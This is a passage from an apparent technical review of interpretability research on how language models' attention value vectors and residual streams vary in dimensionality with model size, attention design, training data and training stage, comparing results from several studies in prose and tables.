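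The prompt explains part of this. Poulis and colleagues compared statements on their own with statements that followed a question about whether they were correct. For simple facts, the truth directions from the two kinds of prompt were almost orthogonal. Differently worded instructions to judge a statement gave closely aligned directions. Such instructions also improved transfer. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred weakly to facts without an instruction but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. Lu and colleagues always asked for a judgement, so the shared axis they found may be part of how a model forms an answer, and may be weaker or absent when a model only reads.

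This would also reconcile the steering results. Lu and colleagues expect their axis to have little effect when a prompt doesn't ask the model to take a position, such as a request to add 3 and 8. Ying and colleagues tested their general truth direction on factual questions of that kind and found little benefit. Steering one model with each direction on both tasks would show whether the results differ because of the task or because of the directions.

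The differences between models are harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B have the judgement axes most similar to their valence axes, and in the experiments by Cho and colleagues, morality strongly affects both models' ratings of grammar and price. Mistral-7B has the least similar axes, and in the same experiments morality affects the ratings of the larger Mistral-Small-24B much less. Three families are too few to establish a link, particularly since the two Mistral results come from different models, but the agreement between the axes and the ratings suggests that some models separate kinds of goodness more clearly than others.

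## Which factors could explain the differences between models?

Model size is the most promising explanation for the differences in attention value vectors, but the evidence for it is weak. In the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, the three smallest models have the most concentrated value vectors on mixed prompts, while models with the same attention design differ widely. The effect of training data is hard to judge because no two models in the comparison differ only in their corpus. Training stage clearly affects the residual stream, but there is much less evidence about its effect on attention value vectors. None of this evidence concerns human-value vectors or evaluative directions.

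### Pairs of similar models

Comparisons are fairest between models that have most things in common. The 2026 revision by Agarwal and colleagues also covers Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which makes several such pairs possible. The table gives the PC1+PC2 share of the last-layer value vectors, in per cent, for the first and second model of each pair.

| Pair | Difference of interest | Other differences | Mixed prompts | Mathematics |
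|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, Pythia-12B | Size | Width and depth change together | 99.7, about 19 | 99.9, about 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B | Size | Depth, sharing of value heads | 21.1, 26.8 | 48.1, 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MHA, MLA | Expert layers, size | 20.4, 14.1 | 50.2, 39.1 |
| Pythia-12B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Corpus | Developer, size | about 19, 20.4 | about 90, 50.2 |
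| Mistral-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | None reported | 15–20 for both | 80–90 for both |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B | Expert layers | Size | 15–20 for both | 80–90 for both |

The Mistral models all fall within the same published ranges, so neither instruction tuning nor expert layers changed the mixed share by more than about five points in that family. The ranges are too coarse to show smaller changes.

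### How training moves value vectors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, propose a reason why value vectors become low-dimensional in the first place. They analyse a single attention head whose output feeds directly into the prediction. In their notation, α_ij is the attention weight that token i places on token j. The vector u_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at token i, so moving that output along u_i makes the prediction worse. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the value vector of token j by

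Δv_j = −η Σ α_ij u_i, summed over i

Each value vector therefore moves against the errors of the tokens that attend to it, and tokens with larger attention weights have more influence. The same step changes the attention score s_ij, the number that softmax turns into a weight, by

Δs_ij = −η α_ij (b_ij − b̄_i), where b_ij = u_i · v_j

Here b̄_i is the attention-weighted average of b_ij over the tokens that i attends to. A token's score rises if its value vector is more helpful than this average.

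Suppose one token attends to two others with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Their value vectors are (−1, 1) and (1, 2), and the error vector is (1, 0). The values of b are −1 and 1, with a weighted average of −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first score rises by 0.048 and the second falls by 0.048, which raises the first attention weight from 0.60 to about 0.62. The value vectors become (−1.06, 1) and (0.96, 2). The first token, which is the more helpful one, has gained attention, and its value vector has moved further than the second's. Repeating these steps creates a feedback loop in which tokens and value vectors specialise together.

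Both value vectors moved only along the first coordinate, because that was the direction of the error. In a real model, training changes the matrix W_V rather than individual value vectors, but each value vector still changes by a weighted sum of error vectors. If the errors in a task lie mostly along one direction, training will tend to stretch the value vectors along that direction. This is consistent with the results from the small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

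The prediction is less clear for a language model, because its errors on ordinary text involve tens of thousands of possible next tokens and can point in many directions. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, the normalisation and the other heads. It explains how low-dimensional value vectors could arise, but not why Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B would differ.

### Multi-head, grouped-query and latent attention

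GQA, like MLA, limits how many dimensions a layer's value vectors can span. *Tucker Attention* (2026) gives GQA's limit for keys as the number of key heads times the size of each head, and a similar limit applies to values.

These limits can't explain the measured differences, though. Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite all limit their value vectors to 512 dimensions, but their mixed shares are 51.4, 21.1 and 14.1 per cent. With only 75 prompts, none of these models could have reached its limit in the experiment.

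A less direct explanation is that sharing prevents specialisation. Under GQA, the update to a shared value vector sums the errors from every query head in its group, so the vector has to be a compromise between them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.2-1B compensates by distributing information over more dimensions. They base this partly on a comparison with Pythia-410M, which also differs from Llama in size, depth and training data.

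Results from other models in the same study don't support a simple effect of head sharing. With mixed prompts, the PC1+PC2 share ranges from about 19 to 99.7 per cent in MHA models and from about 15 to 51.4 per cent in GQA models, so the ranges overlap heavily. Agarwal and colleagues also link head sharing to less orthogonal key matrices. But Qwen2.5-7B, with seven query heads per value head, has more orthogonal key matrices in its early layers than Pythia-410M, which doesn't share heads.

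The DeepSeek pair is the best available comparison between MHA and MLA value vectors. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the MLA model, has the lower share on both sets of prompts. If MLA caused this, it spread the value vectors over more dimensions, even though its narrow compressed vector would be expected to do the opposite. The difference is also small compared with the 80-point gap between the two Pythia models.

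Besides attention, the two DeepSeek models differ in layer type and size. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has mixture-of-experts layers and 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.4 billion for each token, while DeepSeek-LLM-7B is a conventional model with about 7 billion. A figure caption describes their training scale and corpus as identical, but the paper gives no token counts or data lists to support this. The similar results for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B suggest that expert layers alone may not matter much, though those models are from another family and their figures are much less precise.

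MLA may have a larger effect on attention weights. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the entropy of the attention weights falls by 51 per cent from the first layer to the last, as attention concentrates on fewer tokens. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it falls by only about 5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this gap to MLA. The gap is large, but the models' differences in size and expert layers could also contribute to it, and attention weights are weak evidence of how value vectors are distributed.

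### What controlled training runs show

Models trained specifically to compare attention designs provide better evidence. In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) trained models with MHA, GQA, MLA and multi-query attention (MQA), in which all heads share one key head and one value head. They trained every design on the same educational web text, at four sizes from 128 million to 6.3 billion parameters. At 2.5 billion parameters, the test losses were 2.389 for MHA, 2.397 for GQA, 2.408 for MQA and 2.392 for MLA.

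They also trained a new design in which each layer has one shared key matrix and one shared value matrix, plus a small correction for each head. For values, the matrix for head h is

W_h = W_shared + U_h B_hᵀ

where U_h and B_h have only a few columns. At 2.5 billion parameters, this design stores about half as many numbers per token as MHA, yet its heads are almost as diverse. O'Neill and colleagues measured diversity as an effective rank and found 93.5 per cent for their design and 94.0 per cent for MHA. The measure is unaffected by a change of coordinates inside a head, which avoids the problem that two equivalent models can have value vectors of different shapes.

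Head diversity measures how much a model's heads differ from one another, while the PC1+PC2 share measures how a head's vectors vary between texts. A model's heads could be very diverse even if each head's vectors vary along a single line when the prompt changes. The study therefore doesn't show whether attention design affects the spread of value vectors, but its models would be much better for testing this than the DeepSeek pair.

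The width of each attention head may also matter. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares three configurations of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with different head widths. With texts of about 32,000 tokens, wider heads generally gave the residual stream a higher effective rank in the intermediate blocks, particularly at layers 7 to 19. This is good evidence that an attention setting can change dimensionality at a fixed model size, but it does not establish whether value vectors change in the same way or whether the effect would appear with short prompts.

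### Why attention outputs use about 60 per cent of their space

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vectors attention adds to the residual stream, measured after the matrix W_O, have an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the width. The figure is about 90 per cent for the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The pattern was similar in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

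This is much milder than the collapse in Pythia-410M's value vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, 60 per cent of the width is still about 2,460 dimensions. The remaining directions also carry some variance, since uneven variance is enough to lower effective rank. Wang and colleagues left out the most extreme vectors and computed effective rank from singular values, which gives a higher figure than using variances would. Both choices help explain how the residual stream can have an effective rank of 90 per cent in a model whose PC1 share is 97 per cent when massive activations are included.

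The low-variance directions seem to matter little for prediction. Wang and colleagues removed the attention output of a middle layer in Llama-3.1-8B and then restored its strongest directions step by step. Restoring 39.1 per cent of the dimensions recovered more than 99 per cent of the lost performance. The same recovery required 95.3 per cent of the dimensions for the feed-forward output and 96.9 per cent for the residual stream.

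To find the cause, they split the variance of the attention output O along a direction e into two factors:

Var(O e) = Var(Z v̂) × ‖v‖², where v = W_O e

Z is the joined output of all heads before W_O, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. The first factor measures how much the heads' outputs vary along the relevant direction, and the second measures how strongly W_O amplifies or suppresses it. They found that W_O reduces the dimensionality further.

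Overlap between heads could produce this pattern. Suppose a residual stream has four dimensions and two heads can each write to two of them. Together, the heads can reach all four dimensions if they don't overlap, but only three, or 75 per cent, if they share one. The preprint offers overlap as an intuitive explanation, while the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, presents it as the cause. The decomposition supports a role for W_O, but it doesn't isolate overlap from other ways W_O could suppress a direction.

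Attention outputs also can't be used in place of attention value vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 value heads of 128 numbers each, so a token's joined value vector has 1,024 coordinates. The attention output has an effective rank above 1,024 because 32 query heads can average the value vectors with different weights. Since the 60 per cent figure is similar with and without GQA, it can't explain why these models' value vectors differ.

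### Small and large models

In Agarwal and colleagues' summary table of nine models, PC1 and PC2 account for a larger share of the variance in the smaller models when prompts are mixed. The share is more than half in Pythia-410M, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, which all have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and between 14 and 27 per cent in the other six, which have at least 7 billion. If size made no difference and the models were independent draws, the probability that the three smallest would have the three highest shares would be 1 in 84. The models are not independent, so the true probability is higher. The pattern does not hold on mathematics prompts, where Pythia-12B and Mistral-7B have higher shares than Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

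Training data alone can't explain the difference between Pythia models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Pythia-410M's value vectors are collapsed because its training corpus, the Pile, has a relatively homogeneous distribution of tokens, though elsewhere they describe the Pile as diverse text. Pythia-12B was trained on the same corpus, and its value vectors aren't collapsed on mixed prompts. A homogeneous corpus might still affect small models more than large ones.

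The effect of size is also uncertain because the figures for Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B may come from different procedures. The main comparison, which has a stated protocol and intervals, covers only the three small models. The paper's sections on individual models give conflicting figures, in which Pythia-410M looks much more like Pythia-12B, with a broad spread on mixed prompts and a sharp collapse on mathematics. If those sections all used the same procedure, the apparent effect of size could be mainly due to the difference in protocol.

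Depth is a weaker explanation than overall size. Agarwal and colleagues argue that deeper models need more dimensions, citing Pythia-410M with 24 layers and Phi-2 with 32. But Llama-3.2-1B has more dimensions than Pythia-410M with only 16 layers, an exception they attribute to GQA. Qwen2.5-14B doesn't fit well either. It has 48 layers to Qwen2.5-7B's 28, but its value vectors are slightly more concentrated, with a share about five points higher on both sets of prompts.

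Comparing Pythia-410M with Pythia-12B can't separate the effects of width and depth, because the larger model is five times as wide and has 1.5 times as many layers. Comparing Pythia-410M with Pythia-1.4B would isolate width better, because both have 24 layers and 16 heads and were trained on the same text, but Pythia-1.4B is twice as wide.

### What changes between widths of 1,024 and 2,048

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) provides separate evidence for a change at about this width. Xu studied seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. He measured whether the distances between a layer's representations line up with the directions that the model's final matrix uses to score the next token, and compared the results with those for random subspaces of the same size.

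In the intermediate layers, the alignment peaked at 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random level. In models with a width of 1,024 or less, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even as the models' predictions kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu traces this decline to a few dominant directions that move away from those used for the output. Removing these dominant directions restored the alignment, so the useful structure was still there.

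Pythia-410M has a width of 1,024 and belongs to the first group, so its late residual stream probably has dominant directions that contribute little to the next-token scores. The last layer's value matrix takes that stream as input, so the value vectors could lie close to a line or plane. This explanation would also fit the finding that removing PC1 from the value vectors barely affects the model's behaviour.

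This explanation is still speculative. Xu measured alignment rather than dimensionality, and reports that spectrum summaries don't capture the difference between small and large models. The last-layer value vectors might also depend on other directions, since W_V can amplify some and suppress others. Width alone would not explain the results for Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, which are both at least 2,048 wide but have mixed shares above 50 per cent.

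Size also matters less for some other geometric properties. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances on a branching tree. Parameter count alone predicted this tree-likeness weakly, and its effect could reverse between subjects. In the models specialised for mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter version was less tree-like in every subject, with the largest change on programming problems. Size had most of its effect in the first few layers and near the end, so a comparison at one layer could easily misrepresent the whole network. Tree-likeness and dimensionality are different properties, but these results are a reason to compare models of different sizes on several subjects and at several layers.

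### Curated text, web text and the Pile

Agarwal and colleagues argue that curated training data gives a model clearer geometry, and that models trained on diverse web text respond more strongly to domain restriction.

The first claim relies mainly on key matrices and attention weights, not value vectors. In the main comparison of three models, Phi-2, which was trained on textbook-like text, has the most orthogonal keys, followed by Pythia-410M and then Llama-3.2-1B. Three models would fall into any predicted order by chance one time in six. Pythia-12B also has more orthogonal keys in its early layers than Pythia-410M, with an average cosine of 0.05 to 0.10 compared with 0.11 to 0.13, even though both were trained on the same corpus.

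Models trained on web text can also have orthogonal keys. The early layers of Qwen2.5-14B have an average cosine of 0.045 to 0.061, close to Phi-2's 0.034 to 0.051. Phi-2 is the only model in the comparison trained on curated data, so its results could reflect any of its other features. Testing whether curated data makes keys orthogonal would require two models with the same design, one trained on curated text and one on web text.

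The second claim fits the three models in the main comparison, where only Llama's PC1+PC2 share rises clearly on mathematics prompts. It doesn't fit Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile and whose share rises more than three times as much as Llama's.

Pythia-12B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B are a slightly better pair for studying the effect of training data, because both use MHA and neither is small. Their mixed shares are almost the same, at about 19 and 20 per cent, although Pythia was trained on the Pile and DeepSeek on web text. They differ by about 40 points on mathematics, so the corpus might affect how value vectors respond to mathematics. But the models also differ in tokeniser, width and length of training, so this is still a hypothesis to test.

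All these corpora may share some properties of language. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) studies how strongly each direction in a model's final representation affects the output. To calculate the effective dimension, it gives each direction a weight between zero and one, depending on how clearly its effect stands out at a chosen scale, and adds up the weights. The paper predicts this total from the statistics of language, without fitting any parameters. The researchers fixed the prediction before computing the exact spectra of nine models from five families, including Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. They conclude that the geometry comes from the statistics of language. If that is right, data could strongly affect dimensionality but explain little of the difference between models, because most of them learn from text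 with similar statistics.

### Random seeds, normalisation and optimisers

Two training runs with the same design and data can differ because of their random seeds, which set the starting weights and often the order of the data. Agarwal and colleagues use one trained model per design and size, so their intervals don't include this variation. A six-point difference between two DeepSeek models would mean little if two runs of the same model could differ by as much.

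The evidence on optimisers comes from a very small task. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal and colleagues compare standard gradient descent with a schedule that updates value vectors faster than the rest of the model. The data came from a Markov chain that tends to stay in its current state. Both methods reached similar solutions, but the second became accurate and confident much sooner. The two methods may not lead to similar solutions in large language models, which often stop training while their representations are still changing.

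Normalisation plausibly contributes to the differences between models by affecting massive activations. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and note that normalising both before and after each block can keep the variance of activations more stable than normalising only before it. Other researchers have tried to prevent extreme values by modifying softmax or adding gates to attention. These changes could considerably alter the PC1 share of the residual stream. Their effect on attention value vectors is harder to predict, because the model normalises the residual stream before applying the value matrix.

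### Collapse, expansion and compression during training

The dimensionality of a single model's representations can change severalfold during training. Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of the last-layer residual stream at the last token of each text, in successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. The effective rank fell sharply while the learning rate was rising, then grew by a factor of two to three, and later declined again as variance became concentrated in the strongest directions. OLMo-2-7B, which was trained for longer, then went through further expansion and compression. The same three phases appeared in intermediate layers and in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters.

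The phases coincide with changes in ability. During expansion, the models' predictions grew closer to the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, and the match was closest near the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mainly during compression. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mostly correlational, so compression may accompany the improvement without causing it.

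A much simpler model shows how the phases could arise. It has two matrices, one that turns inputs into features and another that turns features into scores for each class, followed by softmax. Training first separates the most frequent classes, then expands the feature space to make predictions about them more confident. The rare classes separate later. By then there are too few dimensions to give each class its own, so the model reuses the strongest directions, which grow faster than the others and reduce the effective rank.

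Li and colleagues found that this sequence occurred only when some classes were much more frequent than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. When they removed either condition, the representations simply expanded and levelled off. Language models normally meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and vocabularies are much larger than the width of the network. Small models have a higher ratio of vocabulary to width, which might lead to stronger compression, although their simple model leaves out attention and all non-linear layers except softmax.

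Training stage makes comparisons between families difficult. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens and OLMo-2-7B on about 4 trillion, so their final checkpoints may be in different phases. The amount of training relative to model size also varies within the Pythia family. By the end of training, Pythia-410M had trained on about 730 tokens per parameter and Pythia-12B on only 25. If compression depends on this ratio, Pythia-410M could be more collapsed partly because it trained on more tokens for its size. Measuring value vectors in the public checkpoints would test this.

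A more collapsed checkpoint doesn't necessarily depend more on its strongest directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in each model's final representation, accuracy on science questions fell from 83.8 to 22.5 per cent in Pythia-1B and from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. Removing the strongest directions had little effect. The models were using information in many of the weaker directions, which a PC1 share doesn't capture.

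### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training continues to change the residual stream. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through the three stages of Tülu 3.1, a public training recipe. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The third is reinforcement learning, with rewards based on something a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

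The effective rank rose steadily during the first two stages and fell during the third, reinforcement learning. The decline coincided with less varied solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems within 16 attempts than before, but fewer within 256. Because each stage started from the previous stage's model, the experiment can't show how reinforcement learning would affect a model that had skipped the earlier stages. It also tested only one training recipe on one base model.

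The best comparison for the effect of instruction tuning on attention value vectors is between Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Agarwal and colleagues describe the changes as modest, and both models fall within the same ranges on mixed and mathematics prompts. Instruction tuning is therefore unlikely to explain differences as large as those between small and large models. More intensive reinforcement learning, which newer models rely on heavily, might have a greater effect, but the value-vector comparison includes no model released after 2024. Wang and colleagues include Qwen3, from 2025, but only its attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream.

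### How well architecture predicts massive activations

Massive activations can help test how much of a model's geometry follows from its design. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked them through the training of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, by dividing the largest activation in each layer by the median. This ratio was small before training. It rose throughout training in most middle layers, but usually peaked early and declined in shallow and deep layers. By the end, the largest ratio in any layer was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B.

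One formula with five parameters described nearly all of these curves:

f(t) = A e^(−λx) log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, K is the level the ratio eventually approaches, and γ stretches or compresses the curve in time. The formula explained 98 per cent of the variation on average. The researchers then tried to predict each parameter from a layer's depth and the model's dimensions. The best predictions explained about 85 per cent of the variation in K but only about 6 per cent of the variation in γ, which largely determines when the peak occurs. Architecture seems to predict the eventual size of massive activations much better than their timing. The most important feature was the number of attention heads relative to width, and fewer heads were associated with larger activations.

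The 85 per cent figure probably overstates how well the method would work for a new model. The data consisted of 188 layers from the nine models, and the researchers kept a fifth for testing. If they divided the layers at random, most test layers had neighbours from the same model in the training set. The nine models also share a corpus and a general design, and most of their dimensions grow together, so the apparent effect of attention heads could be partly an effect of size. Within Pythia, size and design are strongly related to extreme activations, but the results don't show which design choice causes them.

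### The evidence for each factor

The table summarises the evidence on attention value vectors and notes where it comes from another part of the model.

| Factor | Best evidence | Confounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention design | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (MLA) has a mixed share six points below DeepSeek-LLM-7B (MHA) | Expert layers, size, possibly training data | No clear effect on value vectors |
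| Width of heads | Wider heads raise the effective rank of the residual stream in 0.6-billion-parameter models | Long texts only; no value vectors | Likely effect on the residual stream |
| Model size | The three smallest of nine models have the highest mixed shares | Training data, width and depth, and possibly the protocol | Most promising explanation, but unconfirmed |
| Depth | Qwen2.5-14B has 20 more layers than Qwen2.5-7B and a slightly higher share | Size, sharing of value heads | Little support |
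| Training data | Pythia-12B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B have similar mixed shares but differ on mathematics | Developer, size, tokeniser, length of training | Open, but the corpus alone can't explain Pythia-410M |
| Stage of pretraining | Effective rank falls, rises and falls again in OLMo-2 and Pythia | Residual stream only | Strong effect there, likely to matter elsewhere |
| Post-training | Mistral-7B and its tuned version have similar value vectors | Coarse ranges, one family | Small effect in Mistral; reinforcement learning may differ |
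| Seed, normalisation, optimiser | Two training schedules reach similar solutions in a small simulation | One attention head, artificial data | Open for language models |
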